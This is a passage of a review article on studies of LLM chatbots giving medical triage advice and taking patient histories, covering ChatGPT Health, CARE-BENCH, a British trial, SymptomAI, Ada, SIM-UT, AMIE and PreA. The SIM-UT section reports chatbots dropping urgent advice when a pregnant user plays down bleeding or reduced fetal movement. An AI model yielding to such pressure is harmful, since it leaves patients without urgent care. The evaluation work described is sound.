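By a keyword count, 60% of all free answers gave this kind of conditional advice, in which emergency care depended on information the model did not have, and 37% asked the patient a question. A single-message test scores these answers before the patient can reply.

A physician who reviewed 23 of the free answers rated 20 of them as safe. On the 15 most contested answers, the level the physician considered appropriate fell within the study's accepted range only six times. Part of the measured error is therefore disagreement between doctors about the right answer. The clearest example is the asthma patient, who the physician did not agree had to go to the emergency department at once. But one physician's view of a small, deliberately difficult sample is weak evidence that the advice is safe.

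### What the replication leaves open

Fraile Navarro and colleagues show that the 52% rate does not apply to chatbots in general, but they don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Ramaswamy and colleagues logged that the product ran on GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than most of those in the replication.

The replication's six-model comparison also left out the variants in which a friend plays the symptoms down, so it could not detect their effect. That effect may be larger for some models than the original study suggests. In a side experiment with all 16 variants of each of the two emergencies, without objective data, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it for the diabetes patient in all eight variants without the friend's reassurance but in only one of the eight with it. For the asthma patient, it did so in five of the eight variants without the reassurance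 and two of the eight with it.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues write that "the identical advice" gets a different score as a letter than as prose, but they acknowledge that the advice itself may have changed, because the models produced a new answer for each format. To test whether the format changes the advice or only its score, a study could ask the model for a free answer and then ask it to choose the letter that matches what it has just written.

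### Changing the patient's tone

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, studied the effect of wording by rewriting medical cases to make the patient sound more emotional or less certain, or to change or remove the patient's gender. Ten physicians and five models decided whether each patient could manage at home, whether they needed a visit, and whether they needed a test or referral. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of three physicians who had read the original version of the case.

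On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and individual physicians 90.5%. When the patient's language became more colourful, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 points. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did.

A rewrite might accidentally change the medical facts and make a different answer correct. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only cases where the physicians' majority decision had stayed the same. In these cases, averaged over all the rewrites, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The physicians' accuracy barely changed.

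All five models are old by late-2026 standards. The newer models in the Fraile Navarro replication handled patients' wording well when they answered with a letter, but the replication's rewrites were not meant to sound especially emotional. It is unclear how much of the problem remains in newer models.

### Cases that arrive in stages

*CARE-BENCH* tests whether a model chooses the right action based on the information given so far. Hua and colleagues split 500 cases into 1,059 stages. In one case, a patient first describes abdominal and back pain, then adds that a clinic has found blood in their urine and that they nearly faint when they stand up. At each stage, the right action is to ask for more information, advise self-care, recommend non-urgent care or recommend urgent care.

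The researchers tested 11 models on 269 stages set aside for this purpose. When the models received only the patient's words, they chose the right action 33% to 52% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action raised the range to 46% to 64%. When the right action was to ask for more information, the models did so only 19.0% of the time without the instruction and 33.5% with it. Their most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment too early.

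The instruction generally made the models recommend more care, which reduced some errors and increased others. These are the error rates of four models with the instruction:

| Model | Urgent care needed but not advised | Professional care needed but not advised | Professional care advised too early or unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 5.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.7% | 4.8% | 48.0% |
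| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.5% | 17.8% | 35.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 37.3% | 63.7% | 14.6% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy of the 11 models, but it missed more than twice as many urgent cases as GPT-5.5. A health service might reasonably prefer GPT-5.5, despite its lower overall accuracy and the unnecessary appointments. However, only 51 of the stages called for urgent care. GPT-5.5 missed five of them and Claude Opus 4.7 missed seven, a difference too small to rank one above the other.

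The models did better once they had all the information. On the public half of the test cases, their average accuracy with the instruction was 73.9% at the final stage, compared with 58.4% across all stages. They got every stage right in only 34.9% of cases. A test that presents the whole case at once would miss many of the early mistakes. In real use, an early recommendation might end the conversation before the patient mentions the important symptom.

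Scoring was also a problem in *CARE-BENCH*, because GPT-5.5 had to assign each reply to a single action, even if the reply both recommended an appointment and asked questions. In a sample of 120 replies, one human reviewer agreed with its choices 95% of the time and another 85%. The researchers also limited replies to about 225 words, which may have cut off the main advice in up to 14% of the replies generated without the instruction. This limit would most disadvantage models that put their questions at the end.

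The newest models in these triage tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both now have successors. More recent models still seem weak at gathering information, judging by GPT-6 Luna's poor results in Ravenda and colleagues' simulated consultations.

### What hospital records can't supply

Researchers can avoid inventing patients by writing vignettes from hospital records, but then they need answers to questions nobody asked at the time. When Heerschap and colleagues simulated patients' answers in part of their study, they treated any symptom missing from the record as absent. As a result, 78% of the simulated answers were "no", and the researchers could not tell how many of these were correct. A real patient might have said yes and received more urgent advice.

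The records also came from an emergency department, so they included few people who could safely have stayed at home. Such a test can show whether a chatbot distinguishes more urgent emergencies from less urgent ones, but not whether it would correctly reassure someone with a cold.

Later outcomes, such as admission to hospital or death, depend partly on treatment and on how readily the local hospital admits people, so they are not necessarily a more objective standard than doctors' opinions. For example, a patient with a severe allergic reaction who gets adrenaline in time may go home the same day, although sending them to hospital was the right advice.

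## Do people make better decisions with a chatbot's help?

The evidence so far doesn't show that people make better decisions with a chatbot's help. In a British trial run in 2024, people who used a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than people who used their usual sources, and were worse at naming a possible cause. The same models did much better when they were given the whole case directly, without a user. Later research suggests that a chatbot gets better information if it leads the interview, but it doesn't yet suggest that users make better decisions as a result.

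### The British trial

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom through an online research platform. Each person read up to two of ten medical scenarios, written as if happening to the reader. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out what mattered.

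They then said which service they needed (self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance) and which medical conditions had influenced that choice. Three doctors had agreed on the best service for each scenario. Four other doctors had listed the plausible conditions, and naming any condition on their list counted as correct.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models or to a control group. The models were GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted website, usually the NHS's. Each of the four groups produced 600 answers.

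For comparison, the researchers gave the complete scenarios directly to the models:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants using any of these models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If chatbot users named one a third of the time, the control group would have done so about 47% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of care, and all tended to underestimate the urgency.

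The control group had free access to the NHS website, so the trial shows that these chatbots were no improvement on good public information. It doesn't show that they were worse than no help. Participants also seem to have been poor judges of the help they got, since those who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend LLMs for medical purposes.

Doctors have a similar problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which physicians with an LLM diagnosed cases only slightly better than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the LLM alone.

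### Where the right answers got lost

Performance first dropped during the conversation. A relevant condition came up in 65.7% of chats with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+. These rates were 18 to 32 percentage points lower than when the models worked alone.

To find out why, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's answers could be.

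The models also made mistakes with the information they had. In two chats, the model's first suggestion was right, but it added wrong ones after the user supplied more details. In two others, the response focused on a single term that had little to do with the problem, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model gave a user part of an American phone number and then recommended calling the Australian emergency number.

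In the most worrying example, two people were given the headache scenario, which describes a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only one of them mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, as is typical of this kind of bleed. But the symptoms they both described can also mean meningitis, so neither should have stayed at home.

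The second loss happened when users chose from the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, of which 34.0% were correct. Users put an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been almost as accurate. Even when a relevant condition had come up in the chat, at most about half of users named one in their final answers.

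The scoring may exaggerate the gap between models and users. One match was enough, so longer lists had a better chance, and a model asked for every relevant condition could easily name more than 1.33. The choice of care is a fairer comparison because everyone had to pick one option. The gap was smaller there, with 56.3% for the models alone and about 43% for participants, and for Llama 3 it could have been due to chance.

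### Would the result be the same today?

The participants were not ill, so it's hard to say whether real patients would do better or worse. A patient in pain knows where it hurts without reading a description, and has more reason to get the answer right than a participant who was paid £2.25. But patients may be frightened or confused, and may not realise that a symptom is worth mentioning, whereas the participants had every important fact in front of them.

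All three models are also out of date. Newer ones have more medical knowledge, but lack of knowledge was not the main problem in this trial, since the old models already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. To improve people's decisions, a newer model would have to ask for missing information and give advice that is easier to use. Ravenda and colleagues' simulated consultations suggest that newer models are still poor at asking, and only a trial with people can show whether their advice is easier to use.

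Exam scores also don't show whether a chatbot helps people make better decisions. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario for that condition right.

### Letting the chatbot lead the interview

If users leave out important facts, the chatbot could ask for them. Google researchers tested this in *SymptomAI* (May 2026) with people describing their own symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 Fitbit users in the United States completed at least one conversation with one of five randomly assigned agents, all built on Gemini.

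| Agent | How it ran the conversation |
|---|---|
| Base | Let the user lead; its instructions were only to keep to health and list possible diagnoses |
| Fixed questions | Asked standard questions about matters such as location, onset and severity |
| Flexible questions | Covered the same topics in its own words and could skip irrelevant ones |
| Dynamic, live list | Chose its own questions and updated its list of diagnoses at every turn |
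| Dynamic, final list | Chose its own questions and gave a list only at the end |

All four interviewing agents had higher top-5 accuracy than the base agent, which ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The two agents that used doctors' standard questions had the right diagnosis among their top five 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the two that chose their own questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

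How much the interview helped is less clear. *SymptomAI* reports an average advantage of 27.57% over the base agent, which could mean percentage points (putting the base agent's accuracy at about 47%) or a relative increase (about 59%). Either would be a large improvement from asking the user only a few more questions.

Of the 13,917 participants, only 1,228 (9%) reported a diagnosis from a health professional that the researchers could use to score the agent's list. Clinicians checked 517 of these cases. The comparison between agents appears to rest on that smaller group, which amounts to roughly 100 conversations per agent.

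The diagnoses are uncertain because participants typed them into the app themselves. Some may be out of date or misremembered, and the original doctor may have been wrong. Participants could report a diagnosis straight after the chat or two weeks later, so some already had one when they started. A person who knows they have gout may describe the symptoms in a way that makes it easy to recognise.

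The researchers also excluded conversations that a Gemini model classified as having too little information for any medical assessment. Missing information was one of the main causes of failure in the British trial, so the accuracy figures leave out some of the cases where a chatbot would be expected to do worst. If the base agent had more of these conversations than the others, its real disadvantage could be larger than the published one.

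The study also compared the agents with doctors. For each of the 517 cases, two family physicians read the transcript with the agent's suggestions removed, and each listed five possible diagnoses. A third physician, who didn't know who had written which list, checked all three lists against the reported diagnosis. The agents' lists included that diagnosis more often than the physicians' lists did (odds ratio 2.56). But the physicians could not question the patient or look anything up, so the agents did better only at diagnosing from a chat transcript, which is not how doctors normally diagnose people.

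*SymptomAI* measured whether the agent's list included the right diagnosis, but not what participants concluded from the list or whether they then sought the right care. A good interview can therefore reduce the first of the two losses in the British trial, but users given five possible diagnoses still have to decide what to do.

### When people only have to read the advice

In an earlier trial, *Technology-Supported Self-Triage Decision Making* (2024), Kopka, Wang and colleagues studied that decision separately by showing people only the finished advice, without a conversation. In March 2024, 600 people in Germany each read one of 27 case descriptions, which real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. The researchers then showed them a results page for the case, either from Ada, a symptom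 checker app, or from ChatGPT, and asked them to choose again.

| Share of correct choices | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Emergencies | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Doctor's appointment needed | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Self-care enough | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |

Nearly all of Ada's benefit came from people who realised that they could treat the problem at home. ChatGPT made people less likely to realise this, which fits LLMs' tendency to over-triage when researchers test them without users. Neither tool's increase in the emergency figures was statistically significant, and those percentages are based on only 22 people in each group.

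Interviews with another 24 people suggest why more information can make a decision worse. Some participants felt overwhelmed by a long list of possible illnesses and decided to see a doctor quickly because they couldn't sort through it. One had been fairly sure that a case was not urgent, but became confused when ChatGPT listed the most serious possibilities first. Participants found Ada's numbers helpful, such as how many people in 100 with these symptoms have a particular condition.

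In the trial, 73% of people kept their original choice after seeing Ada's advice, and 83% did after seeing ChatGPT's. Kopka and colleagues conclude that users can compensate for wrong recommendations, but their breakdown of who changed their minds is unreliable. It includes 170 people who were wrong at first and then got correct advice from Ada, although only about 141 people in Ada's group were wrong at first.

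The trial also didn't compare apps and chatbots fairly. The researchers had picked Ada because it was among the best symptom checkers in earlier tests, and they answered its questions before showing participants the result. ChatGPT received only one message and could not ask any questions. The paper doesn't name the ChatGPT version, which must date from March 2024 or earlier. Still, in both this trial and the British one, advice from a 2024 chatbot did not improve people's choice of care.

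### What patients did after using Ada

Both trials asked people about someone else's symptoms, but *From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) followed patients with symptoms of their own. CUF, Portugal's largest private health network, had built Ada into its app. Between November 2023 and October 2024, 1,470 adults used Ada there and agreed to take part. Before the assessment, and again after reading Ada's report, they said what care they planned. The researchers then checked CUF's records for visits in the next 14 days and emailed a survey to patients with no recorded visit.

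Germany's research ministry funded the study with European Union money. Ten of the 11 authors work for Ada Health or CUF.

Of the 1,338 people who answered both questions, 33% changed their plans straight after the assessment, and the share who were unsure what to do fell from 12.6% to 5.0%. The researchers knew both the original plan and the eventual action of 717 people:

| | Planned before the assessment | Actually did |
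|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 16.3% | 42.1% |
| Specialist | 49.7% | 29.8% |
| Emergency care | 13.4% | 21.2% |
| Home or pharmacist | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Not sure | 13.0% | – |

The paper's discussion section lists fewer emergency visits among the changes, but the study's figures show an increase. The increase isn't necessarily bad, because doctors judged 72% of the emergency visits they reviewed to be appropriate, and more than half of the appropriate visits (54 of 95) were by people who had not originally planned to go.

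The main result is that, among patients who did not go to the emergency department, 29.8% planned a level of care before the assessment that a panel of CUF doctors considered appropriate, and 64.4% eventually received appropriate care. But Ada's report can't explain most of this improvement. Right after reading it, only 35.3% had an appropriate plan, and the share with an inappropriate plan had not fallen (59.2% before and 59.5% after).

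The larger change came after the app had shown patients services they could book, such as a video consultation. A patient who wanted a specialist may simply have taken the first available GP appointment. Cotte and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of Ada's advice from that of the convenient booking links. The study also had no control group, so nobody knows how many patients would have changed their minds anyway as their symptoms got better or worse.

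The study gives some reassurance about safety. Of 96 people who had planned to seek emergency care, 37 chose something less urgent. Doctors could assess 29 of them and thought that 27 were right to avoid the emergency department. The other two had pneumonia and a suspected wrist fracture. Ada had recommended emergency care to both, but one saw a primary care doctor and the other a specialist. A test of the software alone would have counted both cases as successes.

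The participants were a selected group. To join, they had to agree to share Ada's report with a CUF doctor, which would mainly interest people who already wanted to see one. CUF's patients can also get appointments quickly, and advice to see a GP the same day is less useful where the next free appointment is in two weeks.

### Can simulated users replace people?

Trials with people are slow, so many researchers have one LLM play the patient while another gives advice. Bean and colleagues tested how well this works by repeating their experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. They told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use plain language and get help from the other model. They ran 300 conversations, ten for each combination of model and scenario.

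The simulated patients did much better than the people, choosing the right level of care 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their choices also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

Simulated patients were a poor guide to which scenarios real people would find hard. When simulated patients chose the right care ten percentage points more often in one scenario than in another, real people typically did so only two or three points more often. The two groups' success at naming conditions was unrelated across scenarios. A developer who relied on the simulation would have overestimated how well the chatbots worked and looked for problems in the wrong scenarios.

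In *SIM-UT* (October 2026), Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues used simulated users to find and fix faults in three health chatbots on WhatsApp. One, in South Africa, helps teachers and parents with children's hearing problems. Another, in Kenya, coaches women with diabetes, including during pregnancy. The third, in India, checks whether people can safely join a lung rehabilitation programme. Each chatbot ran on MedGemma, an open medical model, and on either ChatGPT or Claude.

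Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the users' messages from a scenario, such as a warning sign in pregnancy, and a persona, such as a Kenyan woman who mixes Swahili with English and can't afford the brown rice and oats that the chatbot keeps recommending. Simulated users tend to be unrealistically cooperative, so the researchers instructed them to reveal symptoms gradually and argue with the advice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored the conversations, which totaled more than 5,000 turns.

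The chatbots often recognised an emergency but backed down when the user minimised the symptoms. One simulated user was 18 weeks pregnant and bleeding. When she said the bleeding had followed sex and had already stopped, the chatbot replied that this was usually not a problem. Another user was 32 weeks pregnant and had noticed her baby moving less. The chatbot backed down when she said she had felt a few small movements and that babies sleep a lot.

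Mittal and colleagues say that these users added no new clinical information. That is debatable, because it matters whether bleeding has stopped, but both women still needed an urgent examination. A similar problem arose in the ChatGPT Health test when a friend or relative played the symptoms down, but here the pressure came from the patient and could continue for several turns.

In Kenya, the chatbot at first kept to its advice in only two of nine scenarios of this kind, but it did so in all nine after the developers changed its instructions and software. The woman with bleeding gave the revised chatbot six reasons not to go to hospital, including that her partner was at work and that she felt no pain, and it told her to go each time.

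Some of the faults were in the software around the language model. In the Kenyan chatbot, this software closed a conversation when the user wrote something like "thanks", even if a warning about high blood pressure after childbirth was still unresolved. Testing the model with exam questions or written cases would not have revealed this, because the model's answer was correct.

The revised chatbot still gave inadequate advice in one South African scenario, in which a child with an ear infection had signs of meningitis. It refused seven times to say that waiting until morning was safe, but it never recommended anything more urgent than going to a clinic or pharmacy soon.

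The people who ran these tests had an interest in the result, because they work for UserTrace, which developed the method, for the organisations behind the chatbots, or for Turn.io, which hosts them. They also added scenarios between rounds, so the scores before and after the changes are not strictly comparable. Local experts reviewed the simulated conversations until they found them realistic, but the researchers did not check whether these conversations predict how often real users run into the same problems, a kind of prediction that failed in the British trial.

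The two studies are compatible. A single simulated conversation is enough to show that a chatbot gives dangerous advice, such as telling a pregnant woman that her bleeding is probably fine, because the advice is dangerous whether a person or a program typed the question. But even thousands of simulated conversations can't show how often real patients would get such advice, or whether a woman who reads "go to the nearest hospital now" will go.

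## Can a chatbot interview patients before they see a clinician?

A chatbot can take a usable medical history from a real patient, and doctors who read it before the appointment mostly find it helpful. In a randomised trial in China, specialists who received a chatbot's report finished their consultations more than a minute sooner. The evidence on diagnosis is weaker, because the main clinic study scored the chatbot against diagnoses from doctors who could read its suggestions first.

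People in the British trial had to decide for themselves what to do with a chatbot's answer. An interview before an appointment avoids this problem because a clinician sees the patient anyway. The chatbot's mistakes can still matter if the clinician relies on its report.

### How AMIE runs an interview

Google's research system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients by text. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes the version used in a Boston clinic. That version ran on Gemini 2.5 without extra medical training. Its developers shaped its behaviour with instructions, which they revised after clinician feedback and practice conversations with simulated patients.

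Throughout the conversation, AMIE keeps a set of notes that the patient doesn't see. They contain a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses, a list of missing information and a draft plan. AMIE uses them to choose its next question. In this invented example, a patient has a cough:

| AMIE's notes | After the first message | After a question about medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Aged 52, dry cough for three weeks | Also started ramipril for high blood pressure five weeks ago |
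| Possible diagnoses | Cough after a viral infection, asthma, acid reflux | Side effect of ramipril, cough after a viral infection, asthma |
| Missing information | Medicines, smoking, fever, weight loss, coughing up blood | Smoking, fever, weight loss, coughing up blood |
| Draft plan | Examine the chest, consider an X-ray | Examine the chest, consider a different blood pressure drug |

The interview has five stages, each with its own instructions:

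1. **Intake.** AMIE asks for basic details and the main complaint.
2. **History taking.** It asks about symptoms and medical history, choosing questions that fit its possible diagnoses and fill gaps in its notes.
3. **Diagnostic validation.** It asks further questions to tell the remaining diagnoses apart. It then summarises what it has understood, so that the patient can correct it.
4. **Assessment.** It presents possible diagnoses and next steps as subjects to discuss with the clinician.
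5. **Wrap-up.** It checks that the patient has understood and answers questions until the patient ends the chat.

AMIE then writes a summary for the doctor.

Keeping notes doesn't ensure that AMIE revises its diagnosis when it should. Brodeur and colleagues used another Gemini model to score AMIE's list of diagnoses after each turn. AMIE became more confident as the conversation went on, whether or not it was right. In conversations that ended with the right diagnosis, the list was already much more accurate after the first turn than in unsuccessful ones, and it improved with further questions. In the unsuccessful conversations, it did not improve. Doctors make a similar mistake, called premature closure, when they settle on a diagnosis too early. Srirag and colleagues similarly found that the later parts of a conversation did not improve models' urgency ratings.

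Google has also developed AMIE for other kinds of consultation. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Saab, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that manages an illness over several visits. *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, 2026) reports on live video consultations in simulated settings, whereas the Boston study used only text.

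### The Boston clinic study

The study ran from April to November 2025 at a large primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Patients had booked an urgent care appointment, which at this clinic means a prompt visit for a non-emergency problem. They chatted with AMIE from home up to five days before the appointment.

A doctor watched every chat over a video call while the patient shared their screen. This supervisor had to stop the chat if anyone was at immediate risk of harm, if the conversation seriously distressed the patient or could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. After each chat, the supervisor spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. The doctor due to see the patient, always someone other than the supervisor, received the transcript and a summary, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses.

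Of the 114 patients who started the chat, 100 completed it, and 98 of those attended their appointment. The supervisors did not stop any of the 100 chats. This is encouraging, but with a sample this small, the true rate of stopped chats could still be as high as 3%. The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study period, so a 3% rate would have meant about 40 stopped chats if every patient had used AMIE.

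Eight weeks after each appointment, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's records and agreed on a final diagnosis. Two of them then compared it with AMIE's list:

| Position of the final diagnosis on AMIE's list | Patients | Share of 98 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55 | 56% |
| In the top three | 73 | 75% |
| In the top seven | 88 | 90% |

A suggestion that was very close to the final diagnosis also counted. The margin of error on the 56% is about ten percentage points either way.

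The researchers also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those that the patients' doctors had recorded. Three doctors from a panel of eight rated each case without being told which version was AMIE's. Their ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses (p = 0.6) or in the appropriateness (p = 0.1) and safety (p = 1.0) of the plans. They rated AMIE's plans as less practical (p = 0.003) and less cost-effective (p = 0.004).

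Brodeur and colleagues suggest that AMIE's plans were less practical because it had less information. It could not examine patients or see their records, so it had reason to consider more diagnoses and therefore more tests. Neither the patients nor their doctors saw AMIE's plans, so the safety rating is an opinion about written plans, and the study can't show what would have happened if someone had followed them.

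Doctors returned a survey after only 60 of the 98 visits. In 16 of those 60, the doctor had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary, partly because the clinic's staff had to send it by email. In the other 44, doctors said the material had helped them prepare in 33 cases, about a third of all the patients in the study, and had possibly changed what they did in 25.

In interviews, the ten doctors who saw the most study patients compared AMIE's work to that of a third-year medical student. They said they could spend less of the visit collecting information and more of it checking the information they already had and discussing what to do. Some found it inefficient to receive the material outside their normal preparation time, because they then reviewed the same patient more than once.

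Patients' attitudes to AI improved after the chat and stayed better after the appointment. But fewer than half thought AMIE would keep their information confidential, and fewer than half found it honest and trustworthy. They answered these questions after talking to the supervising doctor, so their ratings may partly reflect that conversation.

### What changed in The Lancet

Brodeur and colleagues released the study as a preprint in March 2026, and *The Lancet* published it in October. The main results are the same in both versions, but the number of chats that needed a doctor's help differs.

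According to the preprint, supervisors made remarks to three patients. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, and another explained when to seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had treated a past operation as a future one. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that, according to the Lancet version, AMIE hallucinated in one conversation and clinical information was added in five. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to "as many as six" chats.

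Six would be twice the preprint's count. Both versions describe the same conversations, so the researchers presumably counted more kinds of remark the second time. Although both versions report "no safety stops", some chats still needed a doctor, because a patient using AMIE alone would not have received the extra advice about when to seek emergency care.

One doctor rated the preparation with AMIE "somewhat harmful", a result that the preprint gives only as a number. According to Hits Radio, the reason was that AMIE had listed cancer as a possible diagnosis, which made the patient anxious. The list wasn't necessarily wrong, since a doctor might also have considered cancer, but a doctor could have examined the patient before deciding whether to mention it.

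The preprint describes this use of AMIE as safe and feasible, but the Lancet version is more cautious and states that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Schaekermann (2026) announced the publication for Google in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. That title is optimistic. Doctors said in interviews that they built rapport faster, but every patient used AMIE, so there was no comparison group to show how the visits would have gone without it.

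### Why AMIE and the doctors may look so similar

The patients' doctors could read AMIE's list before they made a diagnosis, so the list may have influenced the diagnoses it was later judged against. Suppose a virus gave a patient a cough, but AMIE put acid reflux first. The doctor finds this plausible and records reflux, and the cough goes away by itself. Eight weeks later, the panel finds reflux in the records and, with no sign of the mistake, credits AMIE with the right diagnosis.

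This could have happened often, because 52 of the 98 final diagnoses did not involve a diagnostic test. The other 46 are a better check, since a laboratory result doesn't depend on what the doctor has read. AMIE was still accurate in those cases but did somewhat better in the untested ones. The difference was not significant, and it may have arisen because illnesses that need no test are easier to recognise.

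The same problem affects the comparison of AMIE with the doctors. If a doctor had copied AMIE's list, the raters would have found the two equally good. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors had the advantage of AMIE's work as well as the patient's records and an examination. A fair comparison would need a second group of doctors who saw similar patients without AMIE.

The researchers also cut both lists to the length of the shorter one to hide which was which. AMIE's list was usually longer, so the raters didn't judge its extra suggestions, which might have included a missed diagnosis or caused unnecessary worry. The cuts didn't fully hide the source. The raters guessed it in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

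The patients were easier cases than a clinic would see if it offered AMIE to everyone. Staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere, so AMIE never had to recognise one and send the patient to hospital. The study also excluded pregnant patients and people whose complaint concerned mental health. Two such problems still came up during the chats because the patient had given the clinic a different reason for the visit, so asking people why they are coming doesn't screen out every difficult case.

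Participants also needed a laptop or desktop computer for screen sharing. They tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent care patients, more than half of whom were over 60. The supervisors noticed that older patients often needed much longer because they typed slowly and had more illnesses and medicines to describe.

Halfway through, after 50 chats, the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because Pro had become too slow on their equipment. They expected little loss of quality, but the main figures combine results from both models, so they aren't exact for either one.

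Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study, and many of the researchers work for Google. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that the study can't show how safe or effective AMIE would be without such close supervision. She called for larger, independent studies that compare such tools with current care.

### A randomised trial in China

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled trial of the chatbot PreA at two hospitals in western China. Many patients in China go straight to a hospital specialist without seeing a primary care doctor, so the specialist starts with almost no information. PreA, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, was meant to supply what a referral letter would normally contain.

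Patients spoke or typed to PreA on a phone for about three and a half minutes, usually over nine or ten turns. PreA then wrote a report with the history, one to three possible diagnoses, and suggested tests and treatments. The specialist read it on the patient's phone just before the consultation. The researchers chose this arrangement so that doctors could not copy the text into their notes.

The trial randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, use it with a staff member's help, or have a normal consultation. The analysis covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists in 24 fields. These are the results for the patients who used PreA alone and for the control group, with ratings on a scale from 1 to 5:

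| Outcome | Control group | PreA alone |
|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 4.41 minutes | 3.14 minutes |
| Value of the report for coordinating care (doctors) | 1.73 | 3.69 |
| Ease of communication (patients) | 3.44 | 3.99 |
| Doctor's attentiveness (patients) | 3.36 | 3.87 |
| Satisfaction (patients) | 3.41 | 3.99 |

The first three were the trial's main outcomes, and all five differences were statistically significant. Consultations were 28.7% shorter (95% confidence interval 22.7% to 34.8%). Help from staff made no significant difference, which suggests that most of these patients could use the chatbot without help. The trial excluded people with psychological disorders and anyone who couldn't communicate by phone.

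Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, considers the shorter consultations the most reliable of the three main results, because their lengths were taken from the PreA platform and hospital records. The other two results are ratings from people who could tell whether PreA had been involved. For patients in the control group, doctors received a report containing only age and sex, so almost any account of the patient's symptoms would have seemed more useful.

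Tao and colleagues report that the doctors' rating rose by 113.1%. Basu objects that a percentage means little on such a scale. If the scale had run from 0 to 4, the same opinions would have produced a rise from 0.73 to 2.69, or 268%. A gain of about two points out of five is a clearer description.

Given its control group, the trial also doesn't show whether the hospitals needed an LLM. Pre-visit questionnaires are much older than computers in clinics. Brodeur and colleagues mention the Cornell Medical Index of 1949, which collected diagnostically relevant information that doctors had not obtained in their own interviews. Unlike a printed form, a chatbot can ask follow-up questions, but the trial didn't test how much that adds.

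### What a shorter visit shows

Because the trial assigned patients at random, the report very probably caused the shorter consultations. Doctors saved slightly less time than the consultation lengths alone suggest, because they spent about 15 seconds reading each PreA report and 4 seconds on the control version. Including reading time, they spent 3.39 minutes per patient with PreA and 4.48 without, a reduction of 24%.

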